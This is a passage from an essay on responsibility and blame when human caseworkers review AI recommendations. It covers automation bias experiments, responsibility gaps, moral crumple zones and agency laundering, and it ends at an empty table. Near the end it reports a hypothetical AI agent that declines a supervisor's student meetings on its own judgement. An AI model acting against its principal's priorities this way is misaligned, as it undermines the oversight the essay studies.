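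The freelancers spent 20 minutes becoming surer of wrong answers, so extra time is not enough by itself. The added step should make her look at something other than the evidence for the recommendation. For instance, before she signs a refusal, the agency could require her to open the pages the software did not use and record whether they change anything. That would have shown her the doctor's letter. If half of her 40 recommendations are refusals and the step takes a minute, it adds 20 minutes a day. At an error rate of 5 per cent, one of those 20 refusals would be wrong on average, and she would catch it only if the reason was in the unused pages. After a few months she might click through the pages without reading them.

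An agency can test whether any of this works by planting errors. Neely recommends adding known mistakes to the cases that reviewers see, measuring how many they catch and setting limits beyond which the machine must defer. With one planted error a day, estimating a single caseworker's c to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 working days. With 100 caseworkers, one day would be enough to estimate their average. The agency would also have to check a sample of ordinary claims to estimate f, and withdraw any planted refusal before it reached a claimant. However many errors it plants, the agency can plant only the kinds it has already thought of, and nobody there had thought of a letter scanned at the back of the file.

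## Whom people feel and hold responsible

Suppose the warehouse worker appeals, and eight months later a judge finds the doctor's letter and awards him the benefit. The caseworker may feel guilty when she hears, or she may not remember the claim. His family may blame her, the agency, the software or the doctor. These reactions don't show who deserves blame, since people feel guilty about things they couldn't have prevented and get angry with the wrong person.

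Experiments can measure how responsible reviewers feel and whom other people blame, but they cannot settle who deserves the blame. Feelings and blame have consequences even when they are mistaken. A caseworker who feels that the refusal was the system's decision may check the next one less carefully. If everybody blames her, the agency may retrain her and leave the software that missed the letter unchanged.

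### The feeling of having done something

Psychologists study the sense of agency, which *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* defines as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. Researchers can measure it explicitly, by asking people how much control or responsibility they felt, or implicitly, by asking them to estimate the time between an action, such as pressing a key, and its effect, such as a tone. People tend to judge this time to be shorter when they acted voluntarily.

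People who harm others under orders tend to feel less responsible, and people who give orders may not feel responsible either. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave to a computer, which fits earlier research on commands to other people. When the caseworker approves a refusal, she tells the software to send a letter it proposed, so she may have little immediate sense of agency, whatever she concludes when she thinks about it later.

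The explicit and implicit measures can give conflicting results. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who, according to the study's preprint, had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AIs, but their implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations. A reviewer who says she feels less responsible may therefore still have a strong sense that she acted.

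Reading an AI's reasons doesn't always weaken people's sense that a decision is theirs. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had seen an AI's reasoning about moral choices described it as a guide towards the correct answer, but still thought of the decision as their own. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." Most of Douer and Meyer's students also thought that a person using a classifier stays responsible. These reports are sincere, but someone can feel like the author of a decision that she would have reversed if the AI had argued for the opposite.

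### Twelve car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations shift responsibility to an AI and whether that shift leads to mistakes. Two hundred people each judged whether twelve cars were worth more or less than $15,000. For each car, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much the car's features counted towards the AI's answer.

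The AI was originally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it would be right on only half of the cars, no better than chance. Participants never learned whether they had been right. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

The main outcome was the number of wrong switches, in which a person dropped a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. People made one wrong switch on average, and 53 per cent made none. The estimated links in the table appear to be in standard deviations. If so, an estimate of 0.664 means that people who rated transparency one standard deviation higher also rated the AI's responsibility about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher.

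| From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations shown | AI seems transparent | 0.192 |
| AI seems transparent | AI seems responsible | 0.664 |
| AI seems responsible | Wrong switches | 0.327 |
| AI seems transparent | AI seems competent | 0.796 |
| AI seems competent | Wrong switches | 0.265 |
| AI seems transparent | Wrong switches, directly | −0.255 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 through responsibility and 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 through competence. The direct path is negative, so the total is 0.217 + 0.211 − 0.255 = 0.173. In Matschak and colleagues' interpretation, transparency helps people spot bad advice, but it also makes them trust the AI and hand it responsibility, and the second effect is larger. Transparency was also associated with more switches from wrong answers to right ones (0.174). People who found the AI transparent seem to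 have followed it more whether or not it was right.

This interpretation needs a lot of caution. The researchers controlled only whether people saw explanations. They measured transparency, competence and responsibility after the task, so the influence among these could have gone in the opposite direction. One of the four responsibility items was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation", and anyone who had switched to the AI's answer several times could truthfully agree. Another item asked whether the AI should get credit. The scale therefore partly measures how much the AI contributed, and agreeing with its items doesn't mean blaming the AI for a mistake.

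The explanations had little visible effect. They correlated at 0.105 with wrong switches, or about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over twelve cars, and at 0.100 with responsibility. With 200 people, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

The direct path also depends on what is controlled for. The simple correlation between transparency and wrong switches is positive, at 0.139. It turns negative only after controlling for how competent and how responsible people rated the AI, and those ratings are so closely related to transparency that their effects are hard to separate. So there is fair evidence that people who credit an AI with the outcome also follow its mistakes, but only weak evidence that explanations cause people to do either.

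### A drone with one option left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied what the person could do rather than what she could read. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to respond. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI kept all six available or greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action.

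In the first nine videos, the remaining actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure before rating who was responsible.

People with only one action left felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. Accuracy rose only when a single action remained, so the only restriction that improved people's decisions also made them feel less responsible for those decisions.

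People left with one action could still choose to reject it. But participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against using such choices to make oversight look genuine.

It is less clear whether participants moved responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. The results section also reports no change for the developer, but it reports a significant change for the AI (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), with a difference between people who had one available action and people who had six. The H statistic tests whether the groups' ratings differ, not which group's ratings were higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people without a real choice feel less responsible,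 but not that they blame the machine instead.

A benefits caseworker can accept a recommendation or override it. If she is like the participants, having this choice is enough to make her feel responsible, even if she has no time to find out which action is correct. But if her manager reverses every override, only accepting has any effect. The experiment did not test whether people feel less responsible when their second option has no effect. Its participants were also amateurs who knew that no real drone could crash.

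### Blaming a system that gives reasons

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can divert blame from the people who built a system to the system itself or to the person the decision is about.

Their argument about the system starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind what she did. A bare score of 0.41 gives the warehouse worker's family no reasons to respond to. A paragraph that weighs his pain against his walking distance seems to come from someone who had reasons, though poor ones. The family may infer that the system meant to refuse him, since people usually explain intentional acts by giving reasons. They may also infer that it could have decided better, since it seems to understand the claim. Psychological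 research links both inferences to blame. The more the family blames the system, the less they may think about its developer.

Lima and colleagues worry that an explanation could help make a system seem to deserve blame, and that developers might find this convenient. They don't claim that an explanation is enough by itself to make people blame a system, and they don't think the system would deserve it.

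Three of the four researchers then tested part of the argument. In the first experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI rejected. The AI gave no explanation, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

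The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. The explanation about experience made no significant difference to blame for any of them. A second experiment, with 406 people, described a hospital whose AI gave a woman with heart-attack symptoms a low priority. Discrimination had its largest effect on blame for the developer, and whether the woman died had its largest effect on blame for the hospital. Across all three experiments, with 1,153 people in total, blame for the AI depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine.

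These results count against the simplest version of the argument, in which an explanation raises blame for the system and lowers it for the developer. They also show that blame isn't a fixed amount, because a sexist explanation increased blame on humans without reducing blame on the machine. But the groups in the first experiment were too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. The explanations were also very short, and a 300-word rationale that answers objections looks much more like a person's reasoning. The AI also decided alone, so participants didn't have to choose between blaming it and blaming a reviewer.

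Other research supports one step in the argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* describes a study by Shank and DeSanti of real cases in which AI had done something wrong, such as a passport-photo system that registered Asian people's open eyes as closed. People who were given information about the algorithm were more likely to think that the AI had a mind, which led them to judge its behaviour as more intentional and more wrong. However, describing how an algorithm works is different from giving reasons for one decision, and there is still little evidence that a system's own reasons have this effect.

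### Blaming the claimant

The argument about decision subjects relies on meaningful human control. One condition of such control is that somebody understands what the system can do and what its effects will be. Explanations seem to give the decision subject that understanding. If the agency tells the warehouse worker that a walking distance of 50 metres would have changed the result, it can sound as though he had control over the result. An observer might conclude that he should have filled in the form more carefully.

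He had no such control, because the explanation came after the refusal and he cannot change the facts it mentions. Lima and colleagues give the example of people who learn that they were refused a loan because they lack collateral, which they cannot easily get. A developer accused of building an unfair system could still point out that its explanations showed applicants exactly what they needed.

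The evidence for this half of the argument is weaker than for the first, because the 2023 experiments did not ask how much blame Taylor deserved. Researchers could easily test it by showing people the same refusal with and without a counterfactual explanation and asking how far the claimant was at fault. They would also need to separate useful explanations from useless ones. If the warehouse worker learns that the system used "200 metres", he can send the doctor's letter again with his appeal. That gives him some control over the next decision, though none over the one the agency has already made.

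### Blaming the person next to the machine

A reviewer may get more blame because her partner is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people in four experiments to imagine a bank lending team made up of either two people or a person and an AI. The team had made a mistake, in some versions by discriminating against applicants, and participants weren't told which member had caused it.

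On a 100-point scale, people gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. They did this even when they imagined being the human themselves. In the last experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 points with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they give more responsibility to the teammate who could have acted differently. Ratings of the AI's autonomy were consistent with this explanation, and ratings of whether it had a mind did not explain the effect.

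The mistakes were imaginary, which makes blame easy to accept, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Still, the effect appeared in all four experiments.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) appears to show the opposite. When a user gave an AI a harmless goal and the AI chose a harmful way to reach it, people judged the AI to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than the user. But that AI had chosen the means itself, so both results fit the idea that people assign more blame to whoever they think had more freedom to act. The benefits system can only recommend, under a threshold that the agency's analysts set, and the caseworker can override it. On this evidence, the warehouse worker's family would probably blame the caseworker. Critics use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where the nearest human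 takes the blame for a system they barely control.

People who act on advice can't expect much sympathy for having followed it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had acted on selfish advice. They assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, with average scores of 35.7 and 37.8. The source of the advice made no difference to how much they punished the person who followed it.

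The cadets felt less responsible with an AI, while people in the imagined bank experiments took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one. These findings could both be true if people feel most responsible when they act alone, somewhat less with an AI, and least with a colleague who can share the blame. This is only a guess, because no single experiment here compared all three.

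### Whether feeling less responsible means checking less

A reviewer who feels less responsible seems likely to check less. *Rethinking personhood and agency* similarly argues that people who treat the AI as the real decider feel free to follow it without scrutiny. Matschak and colleagues add a reason from research on accountability: people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision.

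One experiment shows that sharing responsibility with an AI can be attractive. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave the recipient significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to it were more likely to involve it. Unlike these participants, who were choosing whether to be selfish, a caseworker gains no money from a wrong refusal, although signing quickly helps her meet her quota.

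Research on driving gives the idea less support. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over. Respondents said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control. Drivers may not act as they intend in an emergency, but the result suggests that people can accept responsibility and still leave the driving to the car.

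*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test, in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers gave one group general information, warned another that the system could make errors, and told a third that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led to more checking, but the message about responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more chose better applicants.

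Kupfer and colleagues also cite older flight-simulator research in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Perhaps a short message is too weak to make anyone feel responsible, or people check more only when they expect someone to judge the result. But *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) cites a survey of managers in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI, though the survey relied on the managers' own reports of their behaviour.

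Among other safeguards, Matschak and colleagues propose a reminder such as "Final decision authority remains with you." The recruitment experiment is a reason to doubt that this would make the caseworker check more, and she already knows that her name is on the decision. It would probably be more useful to tell her that about two of today's 40 recommendations are wrong and that the software often misses doctors' letters, because she would then know that there are errors to find and where to look.

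Matschak and colleagues also suggest making people justify a switch to the AI's answer. If managers question only the caseworker's overrides, they discourage her from overriding, just as a compulsory paragraph would. A senior colleague could instead pick one of her 40 decisions at random each day and ask her to explain it with the file open. If she had signed them all without reading them, she could not explain the one he picked. If she had read half, he would pick an unread one about every other day.

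## Whether the person who signs deserves the blame

When the appeal judge finds the doctor's letter, the caseworker's name is on the refusal. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have done and what she knew, or should have known, when she signed.

### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces back to Aristotle. Under the control condition, a person must have had control over what she did, unless she lost it through her own recklessness. Under the knowledge, or epistemic, condition, she must have understood what she was doing and what would probably follow, unless she was ignorant through negligence. Because of the second exception, a caseworker who never opens a file is excused for not knowing what is in it only if she had a good reason to leave it closed.

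Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that no one involved with a learning machine meets either condition for responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. Control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

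A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so nobody can write a complete manual for it. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Nor is the error a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for deserving it.

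In a footnote about a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, he dismisses the idea that a human expert could verify each diagnosis. The system was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. Agencies have since bought the machines and added a person anyway. This closes the gap only if the caseworker can really verify each recommendation, in which case the machine saves little. Otherwise, the gap remains and her signature makes it harder to see.

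However, the warehouse worker's refusal is not a clear case of Matthias's gap. The agency's system learned from old decisions before anyone installed it, and the error came from software that missed a scanned letter. The developer could have found this fault by testing the system on a hundred files with scanned letters. People who could have found a fault by ordinary testing can't excuse themselves by saying the machine was unpredictable.

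### Denying the gap, or dividing it

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that machines create a responsibility gap. On his view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes asking for explanations, demanding repairs and changing how one treats whoever did the damage. People can still do all of this when a machine is involved, and can even direct some of it at the machine. He is right that much can happen without a culprit. The agency can explain the refusal, pay the arrears and fix the software. But the family may also want to know whether anyone wronged him, which repairs can't establish.

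Peter Königs, another philosopher, asks believers in the gap to say when one occurs and why it would be so bad. The first question is hard to answer because people are normally responsible for risks they knowingly take with things they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a park can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, if an agency has 100 caseworkers who each handle 40 claims a day, and its system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it can expect 200 wrong recommendations a day, even though it doesn't know which claims they will affect. Whether it deserves blame then depends on what it did to catch them and on whether officials working alone would have made more mistakes.

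Societies already live with many harms that are nobody's fault, so it is unclear why a responsibility gap would be bad. Matthias himself gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and the public pays for it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, from a moral accountability gap, where the people involved can't understand or explain their own part in what happened. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an account of what public bodies have done. In an active responsibility gap, people who work with a system become less able or less motivated to notice their duties and act on them. They think Matthias identified only the culpability gap.

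This division is useful because fixing one gap can leave another open or widen it. A 300-word rationale seems to give the warehouse worker the account he is owed, although it may be unfaithful. The same 300 words could make the caseworker less likely to look for the letter. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control* applies the idea of an active responsibility gap to medicine, where clinicians who use AI may become less able to meet their professional standards. This harm can occur even when every diagnosis is right and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

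### Herbert and April

In 2022 the philosophers Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued that explanations can close the culpability gap by making the reviewer a person who can deserve blame. Their main example is Herbert, a human resources manager, who rejects a Black applicant called April because a hiring system recommended it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

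1. When a decision can seriously wrong someone, it is desirable that somebody can deserve blame for it.
2. Often the people who built or bought the system can't deserve that blame, so a person should make the decision directly.
3. That person is responsible only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter morally.
4. Without the system's reasons she often isn't in that position, above all when she disagrees with it.
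5. The system should therefore give her its reasons.

The four philosophers give two reasons for wanting somebody to blame. People who can be blamed have an incentive to take care. And if nobody is responsible, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though many people helped to set up the system that harmed her. The incentive may be weak, since Kupfer and colleagues found that telling people they were responsible did not make them check more. The second reason, which appeals to justice, is better, but it doesn't show that the caseworker is to blame. An agency that employed her mainly so that claimants had somebody to blame would be using her as a scapegoat. The philosophers avoid this by making her responsibility depend on what she can know. They also allow exceptions, such as a self-driving car that is much safer than human drivers and has no time to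 hand over control.

Their case against blaming developers and deployers starts from the problem of many hands. They add that each contributor may blamelessly have failed to foresee a particular output, and that the system may have been the best anyone could build, with rare biased results unavoidable in a system that works well overall. This argument fits some errors well, but not the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim, because the agency chose the quota of 40 and the developer could have tested how the software handled scanned letters. It also seems odd to excuse a developer who had months for testing and then hold responsible a reviewer who has 12 minutes. Her one advantage is that she sees the claim before the decision goes out.

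The four philosophers explain what someone must know to be responsible by pointing out that one action can have many descriptions. Someone who flips a switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. If the system marked her down for her race and he has no reason to suspect this, he doesn't know that he is discriminating against her. If it shows him that her college, hobbies and zip code counted heavily, he may notice that the college is historically Black and wonder whether her race counted against her.

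That argument is persuasive for discrimination, where the reasons for a decision make it wrong. Refusing the warehouse worker's claim is wrong because he can't walk 200 metres on most days, and the caseworker can learn this from the doctor's letter whatever produced the score. The system's reasons might lead her to the letter, but she could also find it without them. So a person can sometimes meet the knowledge condition without an explanation of the system, if she has the file and enough time to read it.

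### When the reviewer and the system disagree

In a fuller version of the story, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among the top three for her work experience, her grades from Yale and her foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which without the system's reasons, so the four philosophers conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. If the recommendation had matched his own judgement, they say, it would have been pointless.

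Both of these statements are too strong. Suppose the benefits system is right in 95 per cent of claims and the caseworker, judging alone, is right in 80 per cent. If each claim has only two possible outcomes and the system's errors are independent of the caseworker's, they agree on 77 claims in 100 and are right about 76 of those. Agreement is useful because it raises her chance of being right from 80 to nearly 99 per cent. They disagree on the other 23 claims, and the system is right about 19 of them. If she knows these figures and follows the system when they disagree, her choice isn't arbitrary, even if the system gives no reasons.

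But if she goes by the figures, she will follow the system in all 23 disagreements, including the four where she is right. She can't identify those four without reasons. The philosophers separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what the facts count for. If Herbert thinks April has more experience than the other applicants but the system's data show she has less, he can check.

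Disagreements about how the facts should count are harder, and the philosophers illustrate them with a bribe. April's mother paid to get her into Yale, so the system ignores the Yale degree and also counts the bribe against April's integrity. Herbert, who in this version has a low moral character, agrees about the degree but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A counterfactual explanation, that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, would not show him whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against her integrity, or both. The philosophers want an explanation that gives each important reason, its strength, and whether it cancels or weakens another. They argue that once Herbert has this, he is responsible for his choice, even if he hires April because of the bribe. They don't claim that the explanation will make him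 choose well.

But the caseworker can't assess every reason she receives. She can compare "200 metres" with the doctor's letter, but she can't work out in 12 minutes whether eight months without a specialist appointment is a good sign of recovery after a spinal injury. She would need a doctor or statistics for that. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had GPT-4's reasons and still grew more confident in its wrong answers. Reasons she can't evaluate don't make her any better able to pick out the four claims than she was with a bare recommendation.

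The premise about knowledge should therefore require that she can tell good reasons from bad ones in the time she has. The reasons must also be the ones that produced the system's recommendation. The four philosophers insist on this and rule out invented reasons, though they would accept a simpler model that closely imitates the system's behaviour on similar cases. A language model's written rationale may not meet even that standard.

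If an agency ignores these requirements, the argument could be used to blame the reviewer unfairly. In Matthias's example, the operator takes on responsibility when she receives the operating manual because she can use it to predict what the machine will do. A manager could treat a written rationale as a manual for a single claim and say that the reviewer had the reasons in front of her, so the decision was hers. But if she could not assess those reasons, the manager would be giving her responsibility without the control that justifies it.

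### Advice that nobody can check

Jeroen van den Hoven raised this problem in the 1990s about databases and expert systems. His *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes computers extending what users can do until "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) reconstructs his argument. A user works in what he calls an epistemic niche if nobody can follow everything the computers are doing, the computers may contain errors, and she has to decide quickly without outside help. She then can't test the system as she might test a human expert. If she also has good reason to think the system is right and can't judge the matter herself, she is "epistemically enslaved". She can't think for herself about what to do, or account to others for what she did, so van den Hoven concludes that she is not morally responsible for a resulting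 disaster.

*Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) makes a version of this argument about clinicians who use machine learning in life-critical care. It argues that a clinician who can't assess an output on the spot may have a moral obligation to comply with it, because departing from it would mean taking a risk with the patient that she couldn't justify at the time. In practice, the recommendation then has the effect of an order, even though nobody has ordered her to follow it.

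The caseworker's 23 disagreements with the system show how strong this argument is. The system was right in 19 of them and she was right in 4, so if she overrides it in one of them and can say only that she had a different impression, she is backing the judgement that is more often wrong. Herbert's defenders would say that an unexplained disagreement leaves him with two arbitrary choices. On van den Hoven's account, he can defend only following the system, and the better its record, the less he can justify anything else.

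One of Rooksby's two objections is that this kind of dependence is extremely common. She can't check her mechanic's work, or even her own glasses, and we don't usually think that people who depend on things they can't check lose their moral responsibility.

Rooksby's more important objection is that dependent users keep more freedom than van den Hoven allows. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. She can disbelieve the system and still act on its report, because it is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can argue that deferring was rational, but not that she had no choice. Users may also have a choice about how to act on false information. French police officers once shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Rooksby argues that even if the officers had to believe the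 car was stolen, they could have done something less deadly.

The benefits caseworker has less freedom than the police officers, because her system recommends an action rather than just reporting a fact. But she can check present facts, though not forecasts, against the file, much as the controller can check by looking out the window. Van den Hoven's argument excuses her for errors she had no means of detecting, but not for those she had time to find in the file.

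When a doctor and an AI system disagree, both may also be partly right. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. The guidelines don't settle the question. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor can see that this patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. A duty to comply is therefore plausible only where the reviewer knows nothing relevant that the system lacks, which is seldom true of a doctor who has just talked to the patient.

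### The rationale on file

If the caseworker follows a recommendation to refuse and the refusal turns out to be wrong, a detailed rationale gives her some protection, because she can point to the reasons in it. But if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, the rationale on file shows that she had read the reasons against her decision.

Suppose her managers would give her nine points of blame for a mistaken override but only one for a mistaken signature, because in that case the system was wrong too. Let p be her estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. She expects 9 × (1 − p) points of blame if she overrides it and p points if she signs, so overriding is safer for her only if p is above 0.9. If wrongful grants and wrongful refusals are equally bad, she ought to override whenever p is above 0.5. When p is between 0.5 and 0.9, she protects herself by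 signing decisions that she thinks are probably wrong. The points are invented, but a similar range exists wherever managers treat mistaken overrides more harshly than mistaken signatures. A persuasive rationale probably widens the range.

The best reply is that a specific reason, unlike a bare score, gives her something to refute. If the reason is "a walking distance of 200 metres", she can write "Doctor's letter, page 31: two good days a week." In this case, that also answers van den Hoven's argument, because she can justify departing from the recommendation on the spot.

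But she can't refute "substantial remaining mobility" in one line. A rationale therefore makes disagreeing easier when it is mostly sourced facts, and harder when it is mostly judgements. The agency could make overrides easier still by accepting one page reference as sufficient support.

She may deserve blame even for a decision she can defend to her managers. If she read the doctor's letter, believed it and still signed the refusal because that was safer for her, she had both control and knowledge, and the rationale on file wouldn't excuse her.

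### The nearest human at Three Mile Island

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The indicator on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, which made it seem that the valve had closed. The operators misread what was happening, partly because of other confusing readings, and cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted, and the operators took much of the blame.

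The indicator accurately reflected the signal but was misleading about the valve. Similarly, the feature weights in the warehouse worker's claim accurately reflected how the score was produced but gave a misleading picture of him.

Elish argues that other people had designed the panel and the procedures, and that the operators' share of the blame was out of proportion to the control they had. That can be true even if the operators made mistakes. The caseworker is at similar risk of disproportionate blame, since she is the nearest human and observers tend to blame the human member of a human-AI team. But she may still deserve blame, depending on whether she could have prevented the refusal with the time, information and authority she had, without neglecting the other 39 claimants.

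### Agency laundering

An organisation can also push blame towards the machine. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. The organisation hands part of a process it controls to a technology, credits the technology with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, and so obscures its own responsibility for the results. One of their examples is Facebook's advertising system, which in 2017 let advertisers target people under anti-Semitic categories. Software had generated the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, but Facebook had built the system, sold the advertising and decided how far to check the categories.

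With decision support, an organisation can use both the machine and the reviewer to obscure its own responsibility. It can tell the caseworker that the system is 95 per cent accurate and tell claimants that a trained official decides every case. Both statements may be true, but neither mentions the people who chose the threshold and the quota. UnitedHealth's reply about nH Predict, that medical directors make the adverse decisions, is a good answer only if those directors had the time and freedom to disagree.

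An agency can automate its decisions without evading responsibility for them. It takes responsibility when it publishes its error rates, its threshold, its quota and the names of the officials who chose them, even if they chose badly. If outsiders can't find these things out, a rationale that discusses only the claimant can further obscure who is responsible, even if every sentence in it is true. Lima and colleagues' worry that explanations divert blame from developers applies to deployers too.

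### Accepting a job that nobody could do

The caseworker took the job and has kept it, although nobody could examine 40 files properly in a day. Van den Hoven thinks this matters because anyone with a task also has a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that conditions allow her to do it without causing harm. In his view, a user who depends completely on a system when she makes a decision can still be answerable, because she should have dealt with her working conditions beforehand.

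Rooksby accepts something like this for a person who acts alone. A man who has to feed his dog should make sure he is free on Saturday and knows which bus goes to the butcher's. In an organisation, she argues, the duty to make everyone's task possible falls first on the group, which can then assign it to particular people. A junior employee can't be expected to find bugs that the system's own designers missed. It would be worse still to make her responsible for checking whether her superiors had given the system false information. Rooksby would give staff extra time for any supervising, better training, and ways to report problems, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints centre.

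Rooksby's view is more reasonable, but it still leaves the caseworker with some duties. If a proper examination takes 30 minutes, 40 files take 20 hours. She may not realise this on her first day, but she will after a month. She doesn't have to resign, since she needs the income and the agency would find someone else to sign. She should tell her managers, preferably in writing, that she isn't examining every file, and she shouldn't let claimants believe that she is.

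She should also spend her time where it does the most good. If half the recommendations are refusals, she could sign the 20 grants unread and have 24 minutes for each refusal. This would also be better for claimants at the error rates used earlier, where her review of grants did more harm than good. If the agency's rules forbid signing grants unread, she can ask for permission.

If she has done all this and still misses the doctor's letter, she deserves little or no blame for the refusal. Most of the blame belongs to the managers who set the quota, because they knew how long a file takes and could have changed the number. If she has signed for three years as though she had read everything, and has never told anyone otherwise, she shares the blame, though more for helping the agency keep up the pretence than for this particular error. Whether any of them would be legally liable is a separate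 question.

### Answering for an AI agent

An AI agent takes many actions towards a goal without asking for approval each time, so there may be no recommendation for anyone to sign. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose the time the agent was meant to save. If she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards, she would often be too late. In one week the agent declines a number of meetings, each for a good reason, but most of them are with students she is supposed to supervise, because students tend to ask at short notice.

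Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise most of her control before the agent acts. She writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. After each period of work, she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises it. She would learn from the student meetings that she had never written down how much supervision matters.

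They also redefine her responsibility. She is "strictly answerable", meaning she owes an account to the people harmed even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the harm. The objection is that nobody can answer for something she had no chance to avoid, but they reply that she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. She is exposed to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer an excuse.

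| What went wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|
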